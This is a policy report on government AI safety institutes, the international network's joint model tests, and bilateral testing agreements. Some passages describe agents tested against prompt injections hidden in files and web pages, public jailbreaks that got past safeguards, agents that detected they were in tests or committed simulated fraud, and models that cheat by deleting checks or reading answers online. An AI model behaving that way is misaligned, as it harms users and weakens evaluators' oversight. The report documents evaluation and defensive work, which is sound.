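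The Office's most important product so far is the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. The AI Act sets broad duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, but doesn't explain in detail how developers should carry them out. The Office therefore had independent experts draft the code, consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups over several rounds. A developer that doesn't sign the code, such as Meta, has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

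The part on safety applies only to the most capable models. A signatory writes a safety framework, tests each model against it, and reports the results and the safeguards to the Office. It must also report serious incidents. These commitments closely resemble the promises that companies made in Seoul, but a regulator now receives the documents and, unlike the voluntary institutes, has a right to answers when it asks further questions.

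The Office has legal powers but is not yet a strong testing body. Its power to fine these developers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use that power. Araujo and colleagues identified one unit of the Office that works specifically on AI safety, but the Office as a whole must also regulate a market and encourage the use of AI. It can demand test reports, but it needs staff who can find the mistakes in them, and those people could earn far more at a developer.

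The Japanese Cabinet Office has used a similar division in its planning. Its officials classed Britain and the United States as building up testing skills inside government, the EU and France as relying on law, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea as relying on research communities and open software. They want to combine the best of all three approaches, but Japan would have to pay for each one, and so far its strength has been in writing guidance.

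### Australia, Germany and Poland

Australia announced an AI safety institute eighteen months after praising such institutes. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported in November 2025 that the new body would open in 2026 and help ensure that companies obey Australian law. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which is not itself a regulator, says that it tests new models, supports regulatory agencies, and promotes Australia's interests in international discussions.

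The institute's funding is modest. The government set aside A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. Only A$3.5 million was for the first financial year, as reported in Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, compared with about A$120 million a year for AISI. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, told senators that the institute would "get stronger and better over time".

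The institute also replaced an advisory body that the government had announced in 2024, which was expected to develop mandatory rules for AI. Governments often present an institute as a first step towards regulation, but they can equally offer one as a substitute for it.

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an institute, and AISI Deutschland began work in Berlin in August without a ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*. At first, its staff and expertise come mainly from two existing agencies. The BSI covers security, meaning protection against attacks and misuse. The Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, covers safety, meaning protection against unintended faults.

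The news agency's examples of such faults are a self-driving car that detects an obstacle too late and a medical system that misses a tumour. Both matter, but they have little to do with a general-purpose model that escapes its developer's control. An AI agent that breaks into a company during a test doesn't fit neatly into either agency's half of the work, because the damage is a security breach but no outsider attacked the system. If both agencies keep strictly to their own halves, each may leave that case to the other.

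Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, also found the scope unsettled. They argue for turning the institute into a GmbH, a limited company, for reasons of pay and flexibility. A German state-owned company can be freer than a ministry to set staff pay, a freedom J-AISI lacks.

Poland did not sign the Seoul statement and was not on the list of Network members in July 2026, but it has an AI Safety Research Center at NASK, a national research institute. Reuters reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced it would work with the centre on evaluating more capable systems, finding weaknesses and strengthening safeguards. OpenAI was under pressure at the time over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and had an obvious interest in being seen with a public safety body. The plan is to "explore" methods together, so the centre's influence will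 depend on whether it gets models before their release and is allowed to publish its findings.

### New names for old offices

Sceptics object, with good evidence, that many of these institutes are existing offices with new labels. Singapore renamed a centre, Germany combined parts of two agencies, and France's INESIA links existing bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, without creating a new legal entity. Counting only new units reduces the number of Seoul signatories with an institute from ten to seven, and it is doubtful whether Japan's virtual organisation should be included in the seven.

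Araujo and colleagues describe a related criticism, that safety institutes may duplicate the work of existing institutions such as standards bodies. This criticism could apply to J-AISI, whose staff serve on committees for international AI standards. An existing office can still be a reasonable place to start. The BSI already knew how to examine software for weaknesses, while a new agency might have spent its first year finding premises and hiring administrators. Relabelling an existing office becomes a problem when the staff keep their old tasks and nobody gets the time, equipment or authority to do the new one.

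The best reply to the sceptics is that even a small office gives a government someone who can read a test report. When AISI published its results for Mythos, a minister elsewhere needed to know that ten attempts on a practice network can prove little. A developer's salesperson has no reason to volunteer this, and an official with a general training in law or economics may not think to ask. Two or three competent people could also tell a minister which foreign findings apply to the country's hospitals and power stations, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a full testing laboratory.

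That argument is convincing, but it assumes the office has a report to read. The German government had no access to Mythos at first, although the BSI was in contact with Anthropic. AISI's public summaries may also leave out the details another government most needs. A small institute is therefore much more useful if a larger one trusts it with confidential results. J-AISI has at least some of this trust, since it has led part of the Network's joint testing despite its weakness at home.

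Kenya is the extreme case because it has a seat among the testers but no known institute. Its officials can hear about new methods but may have no team to try them. The seat could still be useful to a country that will mostly import its models, but it would be wrong to count it as a delivered institute.

### The "Bletchley effect"

Mohanty and Bharadwaj's phrase "Bletchley effect" covers at least two claims about why these bodies exist. The claim that the British summit gave other governments the idea is much easier to support than the claim that they would not have built anything similar without the summit.

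Japan is the clearest example, although its officials have not always given the same account of its institute's origin. In a June 2025 presentation, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) wrote that it was established after the Hiroshima AI Process and the British summit. Japan had started the Hiroshima process in the G7 in May 2023, and it produced principles and a code of conduct for AI developers. A year after that presentation, the institute's slides mentioned only Hiroshima, although in April 2026 the Cabinet Office still gave the British summit as the occasion for the first institutes. Prime Minister Kishida ordered the Japanese institute within weeks of the summit, which makes a British influence very likely.

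Summits also served as deadlines. South Korea made its pledge as a host, and France created INESIA ten days before world leaders arrived in Paris. India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, announced its institute the day before France did. Singapore's institute received its new title in the same month as the Seoul summit. Ministers attending a summit want something to announce, and renaming or linking existing offices is one of the few things a government can do quickly. This pressure may explain both why so many institutes appeared and why some had so little substance.

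The summits did not cause the EU's plans, which were older. The case that they caused Singapore's institute is weak, because the researchers and their funding were already in place. Canada announced its funding in April 2024, after the Bletchley summit but before the Seoul summit, so Bletchley could have influenced the decision but Seoul could not have caused it.

Germany is the most useful test of the summits' influence. It attended Bletchley, signed the declaration in Seoul and then left the work with an existing agency for two years. Two months after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the German government decided to found an institute. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that its experts should be able to test models such as Mythos quickly, and he cited the British institute as an example to follow. Germany apparently acted because of a dangerous product rather than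 the declaration, but its ministers took their design from the institute that Britain had launched at Bletchley.

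## The international network of institutes and its joint tests

The Network's ten members launched it in November 2024 and have since tested several models together and agreed on written advice for evaluators. Their tests produced good evidence of how easily a score can mislead, but nobody has shown that the results affected the release of a model.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

In the text published by the UK government, the eleven signatories of the Seoul Statement of Intent of May 2024 listed steps that their cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, and creating evaluations and datasets together. They also wanted their methods to be interoperable, so that one institute could use another's test and trust the result. They did not decide who would do any of this or by when.

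Six months later, officials from institutes and government offices launched the Network at a two-day conference in San Francisco. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and the membership was the same in July 2026. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: sharing research on the risks of advanced AI, developing common practices for testing it, finding shared approaches to interpreting the results, and helping countries at every level of development take part. It qualifies all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member can withhold a result without breaking a commitment.

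The United States became the network's first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). The early priorities were model testing, risk assessment and synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and sound). The members announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*.

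That money was for research and did not give the Network an office. The mission statement provides for no common budget, secretariat or voting rule, and the Network is not based on a treaty. It has no power over developers, so it depends on whatever access and staff its members can bring. Members seem to decide by agreement. When they could not agree in 2025 on how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be, they published the matter as an open question. This light structure let them start within months, but it also lets any member stop contributing without leaving.

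### One model, several scores

The American institute helped to lead the pilot test and then disappeared from the list of participants.

| Exercise | Results published | Who took part | Models | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | November 2024 | The US, Britain and Singapore, with advice from others | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, a test in 14 languages |
| Safeguards across languages | February 2025 | All members except the US | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 699 English prompts, in whole or part in nine more languages |
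| Agents: fraud and data leaks | July 2025 | All members except the US | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
| Agents: cybersecurity | July 2025 | Britain, the EU and Australia ran the tests; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking exercises |

In October and November 2024, before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean teams each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Their experts met every week to compare their work. They chose public tests that were already too easy for strong models because they wanted to study the procedure and did not expect to learn much about Llama.

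One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Even so, Singapore measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

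The teams exchanged their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the limit on answer length and to the program that extracts the final answer from the text. A model that reasons at length can reach the limit before it gives its answer, or write the answer in a form that the program doesn't recognise. The test then marks a correct solution as wrong. After the teams fixed these faults, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, which raised its score to 96.2%. About six in ten of the mistakes it had first counted were therefore due to the test setup rather than to Llama.

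The gap on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, came instead from differences in the teams' instructions to the model. The teams scored the test with the F1 measure, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's answer that is correct and R is the share of the correct answer that the model gives. Britain got 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States 82.7. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the American team asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the wording.

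Debugging could not remove this difference, because no team had made a mistake. The British figure is closer to what an ordinary user would get, which is what a company buying a customer service tool needs to know. The American figure is closer to what a determined user could get, which is what a government worried about criminals needs. The teams found it more informative to report a range of scores for different prompts than to pick one.

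The field learned little from the pilot, because researchers already knew that prompts affect scores. The three governments still got useful practice on school mathematics, where a six-point error does no harm. In a test of a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, the same fault could lead one government to call the model safe and another to call it dangerous.

The American team also tested Llama in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had given it worked examples only in English, which may have lowered the other scores. Members concluded that they should involve native speakers next time.

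### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore led the next exercise together with Japan and Britain. It tested whether a model's safeguards hold in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu as well as in English. The results came out on 10 February 2025, the opening day of the Paris summit, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

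The network's members began with English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and jailbreaks. They then produced more than 6,000 translations, often using machine translation, and native speakers checked them. Singapore ran the prompts on Mistral AI's Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Another language model rated whether each answer was acceptable. People at the institutes also rated the answers, and their verdict was final whenever it differed from the model's.

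On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The institutes did not reveal which model was which, so a buyer can't use the result to choose between them. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English score. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, and for at least one of the models only about half of the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable. On privacy, though, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

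The most useful findings concern the automatic judge, which disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the most common disagreement, the judge had accepted an answer that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one example, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained how to store the hair and recommended consulting a professional. The judge accepted this because of the warning, but the human reviewer thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

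In Japanese, the disagreement between the human reviewers and the automatic judge was larger than the gap the institutes had found between any language and English. An institute that relied on the judge alone could therefore have reported a language gap that didn't exist, or missed a real one. The finding about disagreement is fairly solid because the reviewers and the judge assessed the same answers. The ranking of the languages is less reliable because the institutes used only one run per language and often had few reviewers.

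Native speakers could not solve one problem with the translated tests, which was that whether an answer is acceptable can depend on local law. The Canadian team reviewed the Cantonese answers according to Canadian law, and one of the copyright prompts concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Eliot's work has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping a user copy the poem would be legal there but could break the law in a country with longer copyright terms. A common test therefore needs local versions of some questions, which makes the scores harder to compare.

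### Agents with tools

The members published their next results when they met in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). This time they tested agents, which can use software tools and carry out a task in several steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as having two parts, one led by Singapore and the other by AISI.

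Singapore's part dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The agents used simulated tools so they could not hurt anyone. In some tasks, the user openly asked for help with a crime. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hostile instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to carry out in an unsafe way. For instance, an agent posting tweets from a file was supposed to notice that one contained a password.

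The institutes had to translate about 1,000 tools as well as 1,200 tasks. If a translator changes a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the agent can't find the person and fails for a reason unrelated to safety. Kenya has no known institute of its own, but as a member of the Network it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation.

The larger of the two models passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%, far below the scores for chatbots in the language exercise. The paper takes this as a sign that agents are harder to make safe, but warns that the models and tasks differed between the two exercises. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not do it, and in English the agents did not complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. A pass rate of 23% therefore does not mean that the agent did harm in the other 77% of cases. With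 only 156 tasks per language, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which is too wide to support most comparisons between languages.

The automatic judges did even worse than before. One disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges wrongly labeled a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They were generally too lenient, although in Mandarin both were stricter than the reviewers.

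Some agents noticed they were in a simulation. One invented a false identity, used it to apply for an American social security number and then advised the user to "use such simulations responsibly". A tester can't tell whether the agent would have refused in real life. AISI ran into a more serious form of the problem a year later, when Mythos 5 often reasoned that the real targets of its attack were simulated.

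In the cybersecurity part, AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested which settings affect an agent's score. They gave two open models hacking exercises from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode, let them try each exercise ten times, and then changed one setting at a time. They used the American institute's version of Cybench, although the United States did not take part.

To their surprise, most settings made little difference. Changing the instructions or taking away one of the agent's tools had no significant effect. A higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, reduced the success of one model but not the other. The choice of collection mattered most, because both models did much worse on Cybench. Instructions had mattered a good deal in the pilot. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that evaluators have to find out which settings are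 important for each test and model.

The team also checked whether the agents' token limits were too low. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. One model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench. Doubling the limit barely raised its success rate, because the model had been wasting tokens on unproductive approaches.

Repeated attempts were more valuable. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode exercises on some attempts but not others, so the testers would have learned little from a single attempt. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. An institute with a small budget could therefore halve the cost by stopping at five, at least with similar models and tasks.

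Members can also test in smaller groups. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a test that only South Korea and Singapore ran, on whether agents leak data in customer service and office work.

### From joint tests to written advice

In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They gave the Network its present name and made Britain its coordinator, which the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In February they published a list of points they agreed on, which appears in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, they agreed that evaluators should decide what to measure before they start, and explain their main findings in words a non-specialist can understand.

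The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another machine-learning conference, ICML. They had just completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which carries the Network's new initials, NAAIMES. They wrote it for third-party evaluators, who work outside the developer and test models for companies or governments.

Under this guidance, an evaluator first defines the ability to be tested and explains why it matters. Most evaluators will then choose an existing test, and they should read some of its questions instead of relying on its title. They should also be wary of a test whose answers the models may have seen during training.

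The next step is elicitation, as far as the purpose requires it. Evaluators can easily fool themselves by improving a prompt on the same questions they use for the final score. NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the questions into separate groups, with two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80% for adjusting the prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final score.

This protects against self-deception but makes the result less precise. With a 400-question test, an evaluator might keep about 100 questions for the final score. If the model gets 80% of them right, the margin of error is about 8 points, compared with 4 points for all 400 questions. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb and note that a very large test needs a smaller share for adjustments.

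They also found a sensible answer to the problem with SQuAD2.0. Evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way. But they may give each model different prompts when measuring the best it can do, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another.

Evaluators should then run a small trial before the full test, keep complete records and compare any automatic judge with human reviewers. They should look for cheating, since a model may search for the answers online or delete a check that it has failed. They should report any sign that a model detected that it was being tested, though a model may detect this without its output showing it. They should give a margin of error with every score. The Canadian institute explains why in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions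 correctly, its true rate on similar questions probably lies between 74% and 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better.

This is sound advice, and much of it comes from the joint tests. But it applies only to the simplest kind of evaluation, in which a program or another model scores the answers to an existing test. The document does not cover attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person, or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and it refers evaluators elsewhere for problems specific to agents. AISI's most important results of 2026, such as the simulated 32-step attack by Mythos, came from these kinds of work. The members plan to address agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

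Members have not settled whether every evaluation needs a risk model, which is a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. They also disagree about how uniform reports should be, and they don't yet know whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. Individual institutes have answered some of these questions themselves. France's INESIA advises evaluators with little money to start from the decision they want to inform and ask which results would change it. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more tests of complete products, because that is what people use.

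### What institutes should tell one another

Members from countries with leading AI developers know things that the others can't easily find out. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share. They would ask whether the information belongs to a company, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or threaten national security.

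Thurnherr proposes that the institutes share testing software, standards and lessons about running an institute by default. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods and, once a model is on the market, the results of its pre-release tests. They would normally not give the Network access to unreleased models or their test results, because a leak could drive away the companies whose goodwill the institutes depend on. They might still share these with a trusted ally.

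The Canadian institute thinks evaluators should publish as much as they can and withhold only what could help an attacker or spoil the test, such as working jailbreaks or questions about weapons. It would let evaluators send some of this material securely to developers and government institutions, and it names the members of the Network as suitable recipients.

The two proposals mostly fit together, but Thurnherr is less willing to treat all ten members as equally trustworthy. Her caution is realistic, since in September 2026 American officials reportedly asked developers to withhold new models even from AISI, and they would hardly have welcomed AISI passing early results to eight other members. But this caution disadvantages the smaller institutes. A health ministry or central bank would benefit most from a warning before a dangerous model comes out, which is the information they are least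 likely to get.

So far the members have mainly used public test questions in their joint tests, and none of their reports describes a test of an unreleased model. The tests have therefore shown that the members can work together on material that is safe to share, but not that they can handle confidential material.

### Routes to international standards

The ten institutes can give advice, but international standards come from organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which usually write them through committees in which industry has strong influence. These standards are voluntary, but they can become binding if a law refers to them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) considers three groups through which the institutes could help to write them.

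The signatories of the Seoul Declaration would be fast and expert, but many other countries would not accept their rules as legitimate. Fort thinks they could agree on matters that depend on shared values, such as the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. A group that included both the United States and China would be slower, but it could agree on basic precautions such as plans for responding to an incident. The third possibility is the AI committee that ISO runs with its electrical counterpart, the IEC. It has members from every region, including Egypt, Brazil and India, which gives it the best claim to legitimacy. But it works slowly, normally revises a standard only every five years, and charges for most of its texts. Fort would use all three and have the institutes make sure the results fit together.

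The Network's work most resembles the first of these routes, though it has not produced any thresholds for risk. The members based their guidance on an American text, NIST's guide to automated tests (AI 800-2), and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) had already pointed out that the February agreement reflected much of CAISI's own work. CAISI has thus used the Network to spread American methods, as its new mission requires. The methods are good, but this use of the Network gives countries outside it another reason to want a say.

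In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) suggests connecting the Network with the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, calls the Network one of the "most tangible policy innovations" of the summits. The panel has 40 researchers from different regions and the backing of all 193 member states, so it could give the institutes the legitimacy they lack. The American government would probably resist any formal link, given its stance on global governance.

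The advice may gain some force more quickly through European law. The EU's code of practice already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and a developer could point to the Network's methods as evidence that its tests meet this requirement. Whether the AI Office would accept that is still unknown.

### Why "safety" disappeared from the name

The most noticeable part of the Network's name change was the loss of the word "safety", which MLex put in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The British government said the new name reflected the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but did not explain why "safety" was dropped.

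Critics can reasonably see a retreat from the network's original aims. In 2024 the members wrote that their institutes existed to help people understand the risks of advanced AI and to reduce harm. In the 2025 announcement, ministers and officials spoke mainly of trust, adoption and growth. The members had also promised to work on interpreting test results but left interpretation out of their best-practice document. CAISI now says it takes part to "advocate for U.S. interests" and to counter authoritarian influence, which is very different from building a common science of safety.

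The other explanation is that the members dropped "safety" from the Network's name to keep the United States in it and the technical work going. Britain and the United States had already removed the word from the names of their own institutes. The American institute had stayed out of two rounds of joint tests, but it then hosted the meeting where the Network changed its name, and it remains a member. If it had left, the Network would have lost the government closest to most of the leading developers. No government has publicly confirmed such a bargain, so this explanation is an inference from the timing.

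A new name can also make an organization's work seem to have changed more than it has. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST's renamed consortium still has one task group on risks and impacts and another on chemical and biological security. The Network's joint tests had been about methods since the pilot, when the institutes said they were not looking for new safety results. In that sense, the present name describes the work more accurately than the old one did.

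The second explanation therefore fits the laboratory work better, and the first fits the purpose. Members still study how to measure models, and much of what they learn applies to dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. But they no longer jointly say that they do this to prevent harm, which makes it easier for a government to spend the money on tests that only help to sell AI. The planned guidance on agents will show members' intentions better than the network's name does, because agents caused the most serious incidents of 2026.

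### Effects on decisions

No government or developer is publicly known to have changed a decision because of the Network's work. No company has announced that it delayed a model or repaired a safeguard after a joint test, and no minister has cited one as the reason for a policy. This is unsurprising, because the institutes tested models mainly to improve their own methods and withheld the names that would have put pressure on a particular developer. Vij and colleagues offered developers lessons, such as training and testing safeguards with material in other languages, and a company may have followed this advice without saying so.

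The known effects of the joint tests are on the institutes themselves. Singapore corrected a score that was more than six points too low. After the language exercise, the institutes used two automatic judges instead of one and hid the judges' verdicts from the human reviewers to avoid influencing them. The members then put many of these lessons into free advice for other evaluators. If a government has to act quickly on another country's test result, its officials will have a better idea of what to ask about it, but they will still need the other country to send it.

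## Bilateral agreements and shared research funds

An institute is most likely to share sensitive test results with a partner it has a direct agreement with. Britain and the United States signed such an agreement in April 2024, seven months before the Network's launch, and Britain and Canada renewed theirs in October 2026. AISI leads the Alignment Project, a research fund backed by governments, charities, investors and several companies whose models AISI tests.

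### What two institutes can do together

Two institutes can keep a secret more easily than ten. If each institute had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 4% with two institutes and 18% with ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

Staff exchanges also need detailed arrangements, which two governments can settle much more easily than ten. A British researcher who joins an American team for six months needs a security clearance that both governments accept, an employer to pay the salary, and rules about what to report back home.

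Testing the same unreleased model takes the most trust, because the developer has to accept each additional tester. But it lets the two teams find each other's mistakes before launch, while the developer can still act on the results.

Bilateral agreements don't scale well. The Network's ten members would need 45 of them to connect every pair. In practice, the institutes with the most to offer get the agreements, and a country such as Kenya has little to trade.

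### The American and British tests of 2024

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding that took effect immediately, according to the US Commerce Department. The UK government's published summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), mostly describes intentions. The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, do research together and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model, but they would only "explore" exchanging staff.

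They also intended to share information about all their work, as far as laws and contracts allowed. A developer can require one institute by contract not to pass its results to the other, so even friendly governments may need a company's permission to share results.

The two institutes had planned a joint test, and the Network's pilot on Llama 3.1, a public model, was enough to fulfil that plan. In autumn 2024 they went beyond it by testing two models before release: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering.

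Each team ran its own tests on the new model and on older ones for comparison, then they published a joint report. They tested both models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, as well as Sonnet's safeguards. They had limited time and called their findings preliminary. Anthropic received the results before it released Sonnet in October, and the report came out about four weeks after the release.

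Anthropic's new Sonnet solved 13 of the American team's 40 hacking exercises (32.5%), one fewer than the best of the older models. The British team used different exercises and found the new Sonnet ahead, 36% to 29%, on apprentice-level tasks. The two institutes' tests therefore gave different answers on whether the new model was the better hacker, though the American gap of one exercise was too small to mean much.

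The results on safeguards were clearer. The American team tried jailbreaks that were already public, and most of them worked on Sonnet. The British team could also routinely get past the safeguards. The institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness.

OpenAI's o1 solved 18 of the same 40 American exercises (45%), including three in cryptography that none of the comparison models had solved. In the American test of improving machine-learning programs, it did about as well as the best older model. These abilities look modest compared with the 32-step network attack that Mythos completed in 2026, but the tests showed that two governments could examine an unreleased model without a leak or a noticeable delay.

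### Cooperation after 2024

The two institutes continued to work with the same developers in 2025, though more often separately than on joint reports. In September, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes. Anthropic said that it had redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a way past them.

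These repairs are better evidence of influence than anything known from the Network's joint tests. However, the companies themselves reported the repairs, and companies are more likely to publicise flaws they have already fixed.

NIST lists recent projects with AISI, so some joint work continued in 2026. But the institutes do not appear to have published another joint report on an unreleased model like the two from 2024. In September 2026, the United States reportedly asked for new models to be withheld from AISI, which showed that the memorandum gave Britain no right to test them.

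### Britain's agreements with Canada and Australia

Britain had begun looking for other partners before that dispute. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI's test of Mythos had made other governments keen to learn from the institute.

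Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026, two days after The Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), which is not legally binding, contains both firm commitments and ideas the governments will only explore.

| Subject | What the governments say they will do | What they leave open |
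|---|---|---|
| Frontier risks and capabilities | Hold regular exchanges | – |
| Sensitive information | Improve the arrangements for sharing it | – |
| Evaluations | Exchange methods and best practice | Coordinated evaluations, only to be explored |
| Staff | – | Exchanges, only to be explored |
| Technical standards | Work together on interoperable standards and choose priorities for further work | Common international standards, for future cooperation |
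| Resilience at home | Share lessons | – |

The two governments therefore committed themselves to talking regularly, but not to testing a model together. They set no deadline and announced no money.

The British and Canadian governments' wording on staff exchanges has become weaker since they announced the partnership in May 2024. In ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, ministers said they would "put measures in place" for exchanges and secondments. They also said that AISI would share its priority access to British public computing resources with the Canadian institute for joint research. In 2026 the governments were still "exploring" exchanges, and they did not repeat the offer of computing power. Canada had not yet opened its institute when ministers made the first promise, so they may have underestimated the practical difficulties.

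The most useful undertaking is probably the one on sensitive information. Where appropriate, officials will share it through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Staff with the right clearances can already exchange secrets there, so the institutes don't have to build a secure system from scratch. But most other members of the Network are outside the alliance. American membership could also be awkward if Britain wanted to warn Canada about an American model that the US government considered a domestic matter.

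Australia has made similar agreements with Britain and Canada. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes the agreement with Britain, published on 25 May, as a framework for sharing information about new capabilities, risks and testing. The agreement also prepares for staff exchanges, according to Government Technology's *UK & Australia agree MoU on AI security risks*. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time. Australia's memorandum with Canada lists joint research on reducing the risks of advanced systems and support for recognised evaluation guidelines.

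Each of these three governments now has an agreement with the other two. They can pool expertise and compare results, but they can't promise one another access to unreleased models, because most of the developers whose models they want to test are American. Open-weight models would be a sensible place to start, since governments can test them without the developer's permission.

### The Alignment Project

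AISI has had more success getting partners to pay for research. DSIT announced the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, with more than £15 million for alignment research. The first partners included Canada's institute, two British public research funders, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

UK ministers announced a larger fund on 20 February 2026, as the New Delhi summit was ending. The government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the total as more than £27 million. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's institute and several private funders joined the coalition. The summit declaration did not create the fund or add to it, so the summit was mainly a good occasion to announce it.

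Applicants went through two rounds of selection. They first submitted a short proposal, which reviewers judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, likely practical use and the team's ability to carry it out. Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to improve their plans with the help of a "research sponsor". The sponsor did not sit on the final panel, which UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains as a way to avoid "advocacy bias".

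UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries, AISI shortlisted 101, and 60 succeeded. The success rate was therefore at most 7.5%. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and £27 million spread over 60 projects would average £450,000 each.

Many of the projects take methods from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. They are asking, for example, what happens if designers deliberately make a system forget certain things, which no employer can do with a human worker. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution. The method could help developers better predict what kind of model they will get.

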